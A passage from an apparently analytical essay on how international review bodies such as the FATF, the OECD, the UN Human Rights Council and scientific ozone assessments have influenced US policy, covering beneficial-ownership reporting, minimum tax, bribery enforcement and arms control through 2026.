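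The grade was probably a contributing cause. It kept the subject under discussion between failed bills and gave officials an outside authority to quote, but the banks and the defence bill seem to have mattered more. Congress might well have passed the law without the FATF, perhaps some years later. Committee staff papers and bank lobbyists' letters could show whether anyone who opposed the bill changed sides because of the grade.

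### The upgrade and the exemption

FinCEN's September 2022 rule applied to about 32.6 million companies. The American government was also promoting company-ownership rules abroad. In the U.S. Treasury's *FATF Strengthens Financial Transparency Standards and Updates Evaluation Methodology* (2022), Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen welcomed a stricter version of Recommendation 24 and called the subject an American priority.

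Companies began reporting on 1 January 2024. On 26 March the FATF raised the country's grade on Recommendation 24 from non-compliant to largely compliant (FATF, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). A legal commentary on JD Supra attributes the upgrade partly to the Act and partly to the bank rule. The register was less than three months old, and companies that had existed before 2024 still had until January 2025 to file. The FATF was therefore rewarding a law that had hardly begun to work, and the effectiveness grade remained low.

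Opponents had meanwhile gone to court, and Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes what followed. Federal judges in two Texas cases suspended the reporting duty nationwide in late 2024 and early 2025, but the last of these orders was on hold by 18 February 2025, and the duty was back in force. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the duty against American citizens or companies, and on 21 March FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting them. The courts had not forced the government to make this change, and in December 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Act was constitutional on its face.

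The administration exempted all domestic companies without Congress repealing any of the Act. The Act lets the Treasury exempt further types of company if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree in writing, and if reporting would neither serve the public interest nor be "highly useful" in fighting crime. This clause looks meant for special cases, and Mayer Brown's *End Of The Road* (2025) points out that the Act's own definition of a reporting company expressly includes domestic companies. In 2016 the Justice Department had used the FATF's grade to ask for the ownership information, but it now agreed that the information was not useful enough to collect.

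The administration objected to the cost of the law, which required all small businesses to file even though most are legitimate. FinCEN estimated in 2022 that companies would spend about $22.7 billion in the first year, or roughly $700 each. A government could reasonably think this too much for a register whose benefits were still unproven, although the administration could also have simplified the form or exempted fewer companies.

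Concern about the next evaluation did not prevent the exemption. U.S. Treasury's *FATF Completes Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations* (2024) said in October that the department was pursuing reforms ahead of the assessors' visit in early 2026. Five months later, a new administration abandoned the most important of those reforms. It still supported the FATF's work, including new standards and reports in June 2025, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Endorses New International Payments Standards*.

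### Congress's auditors object

In May 2026 GAO reported that the rule had exempted more than 99% of the companies that once had to report, leaving about 20,000 foreign companies. GAO found no analysis behind the official view that information on domestic companies was not highly useful. In its 2024 risk assessment, the Treasury had called the lack of timely ownership information the most significant gap in the country's defences against money laundering.

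The rule also has an obvious loophole. FinCEN wanted to focus on foreign risks, but a foreigner can generally set up an American company as easily as a resident can, and that company is exempt.

The Treasury replied that banks still have to identify the owners of their company customers. GAO answered that not all transactions pass through such banks, and that a bank's check does not record who owned a company when it was created. FinCEN had also relaxed the bank rule in February 2026, so banks no longer have to repeat the check each time an existing customer opens another account. State law offers little help. New York passed its own ownership law for limited liability companies, but it borrowed the federal definition of a reporting company, so the state law covered fewer companies once the federal definition was narrowed.

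GAO recommended that the Treasury identify ways to fill the gap, but the Treasury disagreed. In August FinCEN made the exemption permanent. Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting* reports that nearly two dozen states then sued, arguing that the administration had illegally repealed an act of Congress.

GAO mentions the FATF as the source of the idea that companies should disclose their owners, but its criticism relies on American statutes and the Treasury's own findings. According to GAO's summary of their letters, the prosecutors and narcotics officers who wrote to FinCEN against the exemption warned about drug money and criminal enterprises. The FATF's grade had been a useful argument for passing the law but seems to have played only a small part in defending it.

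### Seventeen years to arrive, fifteen months in force

The recommendation to collect company-ownership information completed four of the five steps of uptake. American officials heard it, answered it publicly and cited it at home, and Congress adopted it. The government did not complete the fifth step, which was to keep it. The Act is still law, but the duty the FATF cared about no longer applies to American companies.

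| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First "non-compliant" grade, June 2006 | The Act becomes law, 1 January 2021 | 14 years 6 months |
| Second "non-compliant" grade, December 2016 | The Act becomes law | 4 years 1 month |
| The Act becomes law | Companies start to report, 1 January 2024 | 3 years |
| Companies start to report | Interim rule exempts domestic companies, 21 March 2025 | Under 15 months |
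| The Act becomes law | Interim rule exempts domestic companies | Just under 4 years 3 months |

The reform took about seventeen and a half years from the first FATF grade to the first company report. Counting from 2016 makes the FATF look much faster, but it leaves out ten years in which Congress heard the same criticism and rejected the same kind of bill. Courts also interrupted the reporting duty during the short time it was in force.

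The reversal was faster because fewer people had to agree to it. Passing the law required majorities in both chambers and then two-thirds of each to override a veto. Ending most of its effect required the agreement of three cabinet members, and the new rule came 19 days after the Treasury's announcement. Reviewers who want a reform to last should examine who has the power to undo it. The FATF's 2024 upgrade did not depend on that, although a clause in the Act already allowed the reversal that came a year later.

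### The 2026 evaluation

Assessors visited the United States from 9 to 27 March 2026. The FATF's members adopted the evaluation in October, and the FATF published it on 1 December, exactly ten years after the previous one. FATF (2026) covers the rules in force during the visit, so the grades reflect the interim exemption but not the final rule of August.

According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), the assessors called the American system "mature and highly capable" and rated it high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes. Company ownership again received a low rating. So did the supervision of businesses outside finance, because lawyers, accountants and estate agents still have no comprehensive duties to prevent money laundering.

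The grade on Recommendation 24 fell from largely compliant to partially compliant. The exemption may not explain the whole fall, because the new round of evaluations uses the stricter standard that Yellen welcomed in 2022. But the assessors objected directly to the exemption, writing that the United States had not shown the narrower scope to be proportionate to the risks. They compared an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year with the 32 million companies that the original rule would have covered. The smaller figure matches FinCEN's forecast of 20,000 existing companies plus 5,000 new ones each year, averaged over three years.

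The FATF put the United States back into enhanced follow-up, which means only more reporting and a three-year deadline for the key actions. The country is not on the grey list, although the headline of Haberler's *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor* (2026), a Turkish news story, uses the list's official name, "increased monitoring". One key action is to remove the exemption for US persons, and the same recommendation also includes giving federal authorities timely information on who owns domestic companies. The OECD made a similar request in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026).

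The Treasury had announced the result on 6 November, more than three weeks before the evaluation became public. The announcement's headline was that the FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system, and most of the grades supported that claim.

The deadline falls in late 2029, after the next presidential inauguration, so a different administration may be responsible for meeting it. That administration may also have less ownership data. Before the exemption, domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports, a little under half the number FinCEN had expected. FinCEN plans to delete the information on American companies and owners all at once, and has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of the records. Public comments closed on 30 November, and Pycraft had found no decision by the next day. If the deletion goes ahead, a government that wanted to follow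 the FATF's advice would have to ask those companies for the same information again.

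## Reviews the United States reshaped or left: tax, bribery and human rights

After the Treasury exempted American companies from the ownership law, the United States stayed in the FATF and underwent another evaluation. A state that dislikes a review can also get the standard changed or stop attending. American governments have done both since 2001, and the OECD gave way twice on tax.

### Tax havens, 1998 to 2002

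In 1998 the OECD began a project against what it called harmful tax competition. It covered both tax havens and special low-tax regimes in ordinary countries, as Donald Alexander, a former head of the US tax service, told a Senate subcommittee (*Statement of Donald C. Alexander*, 2001). In June 2000 the OECD named 35 places as tax havens and 47 regimes in its own member countries as potentially harmful. In *Treasury Welcomes OECD Report on Harmful Tax Competition Havens*, Larry Summers, President Clinton's Treasury secretary, praised this as a crucial step. The Clinton administration had helped lead the project and had asked Congress for separate US penalties on companies that used havens.

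The havens and American anti-tax campaigners lobbied the incoming Bush administration. In February 2001 the new Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, still endorsed a G7 statement in favour of the project. On 10 May he turned against it, troubled by the "underlying premise that low tax rates are somehow suspect", according to Accountancy Age's *OECD pledges to continue with crackdown*. The Irish Times' *US pulls out of OECD tax controls* reported that the United States was ending its role entirely. Taylor (2001) reported that Frits Bolkestein, the EU's tax commissioner, who was in Washington that week, regretted the decision because the work had been going well.

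The OECD promised to continue its project, and did so on a much smaller scale. In July O'Neill told the Senate subcommittee, in *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs*, that he would support an effort to make havens share tax information, but not an attack on low taxes. Two days after the hearing, the BBC's *US eases stance on 'tax havens'* (2001) reported that the threat of sanctions on the listed places was receding. In November the OECD dropped its demand that havens stop attracting business with no real activity there. It kept only its requirements on openness and information sharing, and agreed not to penalise havens any sooner than its own members. By April 2002 only seven places remained on its list of uncooperative havens.

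An election caused this reversal, not an OECD finding about the United States. Groups that the project had alerted to the threat they faced helped bring it about, much as Chaudoin's objection to international reports would predict. The part of the project that survived suited the US government, which wanted to know about Americans' foreign accounts. In 2010 Congress passed its own law requiring foreign banks to report those accounts. The OECD built a reciprocal standard on that model in 2014, and the United States has never joined it.

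### The global minimum tax

Twenty years later, the United States again promoted an OECD tax project and then turned against it. The project aimed to limit how much multinational companies could cut their tax bills by booking profits in low-tax countries. In October 2021, after a strong push from the Biden administration, 136 countries and territories agreed that corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million would pay at least 15% tax in every country where they operate. They negotiated the agreement in the Inclusive Framework, a group that the OECD runs and that includes many countries outside the OECD.

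Each country has to write the rules into its own law, and the negotiators arranged them so that a country would gain little by refusing. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It owes another 10%, or €10 million, leaving aside an allowance for real staff and buildings. Three sets of tax authorities can collect the money, in this order:

1. The low-tax country can collect it through a "domestic top-up tax".
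2. If it does not, the parent company's home country can, under the "income inclusion rule".
3. If the home country has no such rule, other countries where the group operates can share the €10 million under the "undertaxed profits rule".

So if Congress did nothing, American companies would still pay the tax, but to foreign governments. Few international schemes have had this much leverage over the United States. The leverage came from the participating countries' tax offices, since the OECD cannot tax anyone.

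Congress did little to implement the agreement. The House of Representatives voted in November 2021 to bring American law closer to it, but the bill died in the Senate. A 2022 law introduced a 15% minimum tax on very large companies, but with a different design from the agreement's. The United States also had a minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits, dating from 2017. It applied a lower rate to all foreign profits combined, so high taxes in one country could offset low taxes in another.

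On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury to tell the OECD that its global tax agreement had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. He also told it to look for foreign taxes that treated American companies unfairly. In May the House passed a tax bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries with such taxes by up to 20 percentage points. In late June the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the agreement, and Congress dropped the proposed increase.

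The Inclusive Framework turned the G7's promise into detailed rules on 5 January 2026. The new rules exempt groups with an American parent from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, on the grounds that American law already taxes their profits robustly enough, as Mayer Brown (2026) explains. According to EY (2026), the exemption covers financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, and the companies must still pay domestic top-up taxes. In the example, the low-tax country can still collect its €10 million. If it doesn't, no other foreign government can do so under these rules, and only the older American tax applies.

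The exemption is open to any country with an eligible tax system, but only the United States qualified when the 147 members agreed to it, according to RSM. Critics summarised by RegFollower say it favours powerful multinationals and shifts momentum on tax reform from the OECD to the United Nations. The United States walked out of the UN's tax negotiations in February 2025, so moving tax reform there would not bring it back. Participating countries still use the OECD, and in October 2026 they asked it to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

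The minimum tax reached the third step of uptake in Washington, because its supporters in Congress cited the agreement but failed to pass the tax. Meanwhile, 146 other governments accepted a change that suited the United States.

### A law the United States exported

The history of foreign bribery gives more support to the idea that a dominant state will change its own law. After the Watergate scandal, investigators found that American multinationals had been bribing foreign officials on a large scale. In 1977 Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the first law of its kind, according to Transparency International. American companies then complained that foreign competitors could still pay bribes. In 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an agreement among OECD countries, and in 1997 they signed the Anti-Bribery Convention, a binding treaty that requires its parties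 to make bribing foreign officials a crime. The parties review one another through the OECD Working Group on Bribery.

To join the convention, the United States had to amend the FCPA. A 1998 law extended it to foreigners who arrange bribes on American soil and to bribes for officials of international organisations. These changes are still in force, and they pass the counterfactual test fairly easily, because Congress made them to carry out the convention. But the United States had sought the convention for a decade, and it accepted small changes at home to get large ones abroad, as theories of reciprocity describe.

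The working group's later reviews of the United States achieved less. In 2010 it recommended that American agencies gather their scattered guidance on the FCPA in one place, and in November 2012 they published a long guide. But the agencies were also under more vocal pressure from the US Chamber of Commerce, which had been demanding clearer guidance. The group also asked the agencies to reconsider the exception for "facilitating payments", small sums that speed up routine official work, but the exception remains.

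### The pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). The order stopped new investigations and enforcement actions unless the attorney general, Pam Bondi, approved them, according to the International Bar Association's *Pause on FCPA an 'unwelcome signal' for global fight against bribery*. The administration argued that the law had become unpredictable and hurt American competitiveness.

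The sharpest criticism came from people outside the working group. Three days after the order, former chairs of the group and former OECD general counsels wrote to Bondi that a long pause would expose American companies to more demands for bribes. The signatories no longer spoke for the OECD, although Global Finance presented their letter as the organisation's own case. One of them, Nicola Bonucci, accepted that American companies had once been at a real disadvantage but argued that the complaint was now out of date. On 19 February Transparency International (2025) wrote to the working group, urging it to discuss the pause at its March meeting.

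OECD Working Group on Bribery (2025), the public summary of that meeting, records that members "heard" an oral update from the United States on the order. It uses the same neutral verb for Hungary's presentation of its action plan. The group was more critical of Denmark, which had filed its reports late. It noted the delay "with regret", voiced concern about Denmark's limited engagement and decided to invite the Danish ambassador to the June meeting. Procedure may explain part of the contrast, since Denmark had missed fixed deadlines, whereas the American delegates came and explained a policy that was less than four weeks old.

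Still, the working group has been much tougher on another large country, Britain. In December 2006 British prosecutors dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the defence company BAE. The group publicly expressed serious concern, sent a team for an extra review and in 2008 severely criticised Britain's outdated bribery law. Parliament passed a new one in 2010. The group's pressure was not the only cause, since British law reformers had drafted a bill by then and American prosecutors were pursuing BAE. There is no sign that the group has treated the United States this way since the pause.

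American enforcement has partly resumed. In June 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to concentrate on bribery that helps drug cartels, deprives American companies of contracts or threatens national security. These were the president's priorities, not the working group's. The department's first FCPA indictment since the pause, unsealed on 11 August, charged two Mexican nationals (Miller & Chevalier, 2025). Prosecutions of individuals have continued. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former aircraft-maintenance sales manager pleaded guilty that month. But prosecutors had announced the charges against him in 2013, and police in Panama caught him only in May 2026. *A Year Later* (Nephew, 2026) concludes that the pause, staff cuts and reversed sanctions have weakened American enforcement.

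Other countries did not immediately follow the American example. Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint taskforce of anti-corruption prosecutors on 20 March 2025, and Ukraine completed its accession to the OECD anti-bribery convention in December 2026. Ukraine's foreign minister called this a milestone towards OECD membership (Mukhina 2026, *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact*). A country that wants to join the OECD has a reason to obey its rules that the United States, a founding member, lacks.

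### Reading the acceptance rate

The Universal Periodic Review is the UN Human Rights Council's examination of every UN member's human rights record, held about every five years. The government submits a report, the UN human rights office compiles what UN bodies have found, and campaign groups send in evidence. Diplomats from other states then question the government's delegation in Geneva and make recommendations. Three states, known as the "troika", help to write up the session. The government replies to each recommendation by either supporting it or "noting" it, which is a polite way of declining it. The Council does not grade governments or penalise them.

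Under these rules a high acceptance rate is normal. States accept 74% of their recommendations on average, according to *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025) by CGLJ, a centre at Northeastern University's law school. In its second review, in 2015, the United States accepted 260 of 343 (76%) in whole or in part, which an American official rounded up to "approximately 80%". In the third round the figure was 280 of 347 (81%), according to UN Geneva (2021).

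The written American replies, which the Council published as addenda to its reports, make it possible to separate full from partial support:

| | 2015 reply | 2021 reply |
|---|---|---|
| Supported in full | 155 (45%) | 175 (50%) |
| Supported in part | 105 (31%) | 105 (30%) |
| Not supported | 83 (24%) | 67 (19%) |

Even when the United States fully supports a recommendation, it commits itself to little. In its reply to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2015), it explained that it supported recommendations to do things it was already doing, to pursue ideals it might never achieve, and to "consider" ratifying treaties. Its main outright refusals were on the death penalty, where it rejected 30 recommendations in a single paragraph.

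The rise in 2021 came more from an election than from the review. Diplomats questioned the Trump administration in November 2020, days after President Trump had lost the election, and the Biden administration wrote the reply in March 2021. In that reply, an addendum to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2021), the new government supported recommendations on discrimination, family separation and climate change, and pointed to steps it had taken in its first weeks, such as rejoining the Paris Agreement. President Biden had campaigned on these policies, so they fail the counterfactual test. President Trump revoked several of them when he returned to office in January 2025.

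Some recommendations did ask for something new. At its first review, in 2010, the United States accepted France's proposal to study why the death penalty falls unequally on different races, and Haiti's proposal to review whether mandatory minimum sentences also fall unequally. Human Rights Watch (2015) found that the government had done neither. These were among the easiest promises to keep, since the government could have ordered a study without asking Congress to change a law.

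### Two empty chairs

In 2021, while seeking a seat on the UN Human Rights Council, the American government wrote that concerns about any country's human rights, "including our own", were proper matters for international discussion. But the United States stopped contributing to other countries' reviews on the day of President Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, according to C-Fam, a conservative campaign group. In February he announced that it was leaving the Council, although it was no longer a member. In August it became the first state to decline to submit a report for its own review.

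On 7 November 2025 the US delegation did not appear for its human rights review. The Human Rights Council adopted a decision on "non-cooperation", urged the United States to return and postponed the review until 2026 (Raja, 2025, *Human Rights Council regrets US no-show at its human rights review*). There was some reason to hope it would return, because Israel had stayed away in early 2013 and went through its review ten months later (TRT World).

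The United States stayed away again on 10 November 2026. The Council holds that it cannot review a state in its absence, so it postponed the session once more, to January 2027. A State Department spokesperson told the Associated Press that the government gave the Council "no credibility", accusing it of anti-American rhetoric and of failing to condemn the worst violators. In Naharnet's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026), Eric Tistounet, the Council's first secretary, warned that the absence of the leading power puts the whole system in trouble. In *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026), the campaign group ISHR calls on the Council to respond with tighter scrutiny.

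### Which bodies the United States left

The Council is one of many bodies that the United States has left or is leaving. On 20 January 2025 President Trump gave notice that the country would leave the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement, and both withdrawals took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered officials to pull out of 66 more international organisations and agreements, 31 of them linked to the UN. The United States is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 2026.

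When a state leaves an international body, it can hurt everyone else who relies on that body's advice. The United States was the WHO's largest funder before it left, and the organisation cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The threat of a US exit gives the staff of any such body a strong motive to stay on good terms with Washington, as Malis and colleagues' model of lending would predict.

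The case for a gentler adviser follows from this. A frank report annoys the dominant state, which can easily leave and take its money and its officials' attention with it. Nobody in its government then has to read the next report. On this view, the adviser should give up some candour to preserve the relationship for when it matters. The opposite view is that an adviser who never contradicts the state has no influence to lose, so keeping the state involved does nothing to change its policy.

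A simple calculation shows where the two views differ. Suppose that each frank review by the maritime council has a 5% chance of changing Norland's policy and a 10% chance of making Norland leave afterwards. Norland then stays for ten reviews on average, and the council can expect to change its policy 0.5 times. If softening the reports cuts the chance of change to 1% and the chance of exit to 5%, Norland stays for twenty reviews on average, but the expected number of changes falls to 0.2. Because softening cuts the chance of change per review by four-fifths, it increases the expected number of changes only if it cuts the risk of exit by more than four-fifths, to below 2%. A council that always agrees with Norland can expect no changes, however long Norland stays.

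Whether softening does reduce the risk of exit is therefore the crux, and the American record gives little support to the idea:

| Body | What it had recently asked or told the United States | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | Reverse the tariffs and cut the deficit | Still a member |
| FATF | End the exemption for company owners | Still a member |
| OECD tax negotiations | Adopt a 15% minimum tax in every country | Still taking part, with an exemption |
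| OECD Working Group on Bribery | Explain the enforcement pause | Still a party to the convention |
| Human Rights Council | 347 recommendations in 2020 | Refuses to take part |
| World Health Organization | No regular review of American policy | Left |
| UNESCO | No regular review of American policy | Leaving |

The United States stayed in the FATF, which graded it in plain terms, and in the IMF, which criticised its central economic policy. It withdrew from the Universal Periodic Review even though it could choose which recommendations to accept, and it began to withdraw before anyone had made a recommendation in the new round. The WHO and UNESCO did not regularly review the United States.

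How much control the United States has over a body, and how useful the body is to it, fit the pattern better than how frank the body's reviews are. The United States has the most votes in the IMF, and the FATF's lists put pressure on Iran and North Korea. In the Human Rights Council it is one state among many, and Cuba criticised it there in November 2025. But seven bodies under one president are a small sample, and the IMF's record of self-censorship suggests that some of its reports might have been harsher if its staff had felt safer. The United States also took part in the Universal Periodic Review in President Trump's first term, two years after he withdrew it from the Council, so even the same president does not always respond in the same way.

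By narrowing its tax project in 2001 and exempting American companies in 2026, the OECD kept the United States involved and saved part of each scheme for everyone else. In exchange, it gave up the parts that would have constrained the United States. These concessions did not influence American policy, though a negotiator who wants a working tax system in 146 other places could reasonably accept them. On bribery, the working group's mildness in March 2025 may have helped to keep the United States in the convention, though nothing suggests that Washington was about to leave.

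Candour also helps reviewers in the long run. Later presidents have often reversed American exits. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2003 and again in 2023, and the Paris Agreement in 2021. Senators in 2008 and the Justice Department in 2016 could quote the FATF's 2006 grade on company ownership because the FATF had not softened it. The Human Rights Council has no such finding for the next administration to use, because its review cannot go ahead until the government takes part. It still receives evidence from campaign groups and the UN human rights office, neither of which needs an American delegation to be present.

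## Scientific assessments and the great powers: ozone, arms control and climate

A scientific panel reviews research rather than grading governments, and it can usually finish its work even if one government stays away. Its findings influence a state only by changing what officials, firms or voters believe. The best evidence that this can happen in a dominant state comes from efforts to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 the United States led the negotiation of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

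### The ozone assessment of 1985

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, where they break apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned most CFC propellants without waiting for other countries.

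Concern about ozone loss faded when the estimates fell. In 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences put the likely loss at 2–4%, compared with earlier estimates of 10–15%. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, stopped funding its research on substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) note in *There's Money in the Air* that the Reagan administration also disliked new regulation, so the lower estimates were not the only reason for the lull.

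In late 1984 the American space agency, NASA, began coordinating a much larger review. Its seven sponsors included two other American agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the European Commission. The opening chapter, *Introduction and Science Summary*, describes how about 150 scientists from 11 countries drafted the chapters in more than 30 small meetings. The Soviet Union, China and India were not among those countries. In July 1985, 32 people met in a Swiss village to criticise the drafts.

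The scientists concluded that continued growth in CFC emissions would cause large losses of ozone. But their models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed level, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), the chief American negotiator's testimony to the Senate. British scientists had meanwhile reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. None of the models had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists did not yet agree on its cause.

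### DuPont changes its mind

Maxwell and Briscoe describe how the assessment's methods were taken up at DuPont, the company with the most to lose from limits on CFCs. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated future ozone loss using models and assumptions similar to those in the 1985 assessment. They added evidence that CFC production was growing again, because increased use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in aerosols. Almost every scenario showed a significant loss. They recommended that the world hold production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

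In September 1986, three months before formal negotiations opened, DuPont announced that it now supported worldwide limits on CFC emissions. In the company's statement, Joseph Glas, who ran its CFC division, still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger. But he thought limits were prudent because nobody could say how much growth in emissions was safe. He added that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if companies had an incentive to make them.

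DuPont also had strong commercial reasons to support a treaty. CFCs were no longer very profitable, partly because the aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity. The company expected substitutes to sell for 5–10 times as much, and customers would pay that only if governments restricted the cheaper product. DuPont also feared strict American regulation that would leave its European competitors alone. The aerosol ban had done this, and American producers lost about 20% of the world market as a result. A treaty would bind the Europeans too. According to ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomacy, a State Department official understood this and thought that putting all countries on the same footing might be the only way to win industry's support.

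The assessment probably affected the timing of DuPont's decision. By 1986 the company had had commercial reasons for the decision for years, and had spent those years arguing for delay. However, the ozone hole had alarmed the public by then, and Steed believed that strict domestic regulation was coming anyway. DuPont's scientists used the assessment's method to persuade their managers, but the managers might have reached the same decision a little later without it.

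### What the United States stood to gain

Within the US government, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted deep cuts, while the White House budget office was sceptical. Some officials tried to reverse the American position late in the negotiations and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) quotes a senior participant who said the big break was a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers. It found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even on industry's estimate.

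The EPA's estimates, which Sunstein takes from the economist Scott Barrett, show how one-sided the calculation was. The money is in billions of 1985 dollars and counts only effects on the United States:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

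Most of the benefit came from avoided illness. The EPA expected more than five million additional Americans to die of skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if countries halved CFC use. These projections cover nearly two centuries, and the estimated benefit depends on debatable choices about how to value lives in the distant future. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits sixtyfold, the United States would still have gained by acting alone.

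The last row shows why the United States wanted a treaty anyway. By 2100, growth in CFCs elsewhere would have wiped out nearly all the protection from American cuts. Other countries' participation was worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States and, by the EPA's figures, cost it nothing extra.

These figures cannot all have influenced the negotiators. EPA published the final version of its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) in August of that year, after the Senate had ratified the treaty. The Council of Economic Advisers' study is better evidence of influence, because officials had it while they were still arguing.

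### Self-interest or shared expertise?

Sunstein concludes that American support for the protocol came from a purely domestic comparison of costs and benefits. Barrett's account is similar but puts more weight on enforcement through the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members, which would deter them from joining late or attracting CFC factories. The political scientist Peter Haas credits an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and want governments to act on it. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992) describes scientists and officials in several countries gathering the evidence, taking it to governments and manufacturers, and helping them write their policies. Benedick likewise calls science the indispensable element.

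The two explanations overlap, because US officials needed the experts to work out where the national interest lay. American delegates said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols in 1978 if they had known what they had since learned. By 1987 the same president's government was proposing cuts of 95%. Americans were no more prone to skin cancer in 1987 than in 1982, but the scientific estimates had changed. US support for controls weakened as those estimates fell in the early 1980s and strengthened as they rose after 1985, as we would expect if expert findings mattered.

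Self-interest better explains why governments with access to the same science disagreed. Britain, home of the CFC producer Imperial Chemical Industries, resisted controls even though British scientists had discovered the ozone hole. The European Commission had co-sponsored the assessment, yet the Europeans wanted only a freeze. The final 50% cut was a compromise. Edward Parson, a historian of the treaty whom Sunstein cites, thinks the most important reason it went so far was that American officials took an extreme position and held it for months.

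The advice to the United States also came largely from Americans. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the people Haas had in mind, lists mostly Americans at universities and federal agencies, and includes Benedick. NASA ran the assessment. To a large extent, American scientists persuaded their own government and used an international report to make the case abroad.

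The Montreal Protocol required more change than critics of such agreements suggest. Downs and colleagues pointed out that most of the cuts in CFCs came before ratification, but uses other than aerosols were growing by the mid-1980s, so halving CFCs required a real change. Some of the early cuts may also have been a response to the negotiations.

The findings that followed the treaty had a clearer effect. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were responsible. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end production by 2000, and President George H. W. Bush later moved the American deadline to the end of 1995. DuPont had been moving toward substitutes since 1986, but the new evidence led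 both the company and the governments to act faster. The phase-out also lasted, unlike most of the American reforms that other international bodies had asked for.

### How American strategists' ideas reached Moscow

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. American strategists at universities and research institutes had worked out the reasoning for such limits in the late 1950s and the 1960s.

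Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's. The victim can still fire 200 back, so neither side dares to attack. Now suppose the attacker can shoot down 190 of those 200. In a crisis, its leaders may think they could survive a war if they struck first. The victim can foresee this and will build more missiles. Missile defences therefore make war more likely and the arms race more expensive, so both sides are safer without them.

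*The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces how this theory became policy. The strategists advised the American government, and some joined it. They helped set the agenda for the talks and think through bargaining positions, and they proposed ways to verify, review and withdraw from the treaty. They also passed their ideas to the Soviet Union. American and Soviet scientists had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings on nuclear weapons where they could talk without committing their governments.

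The Soviet Union seemed to change its mind about missile defences. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against them to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected the argument and insisted that defending one's own people was moral. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that allowed each side only two defended sites.

If Adler is right, American experts with no leverage over the Soviet Union changed its policy, even though it regarded their country as its main enemy. But the Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign the 1972 treaty. Their defences around Moscow were poor, and the United States was likely to win a race to build better ones. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful arms treaties have served several purposes at once, and that the 1972 treaty's supporters could present it as a step towards disarmament, a source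 of stability or a way to gain an advantage. A Soviet general could accept the limits without believing the American theory about stability. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need Soviet records showing whether officials used that theory in arguments among themselves.

The treaty lasted thirty years. The Clinton administration tried to amend it to allow a small defence against countries such as North Korea. The talks failed, and CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes how they prepared the way for George W. Bush's decision to abandon it. The United States left in 2002. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Washington was most worried about threats from states that had never signed the treaty.

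### Listening for nuclear tests

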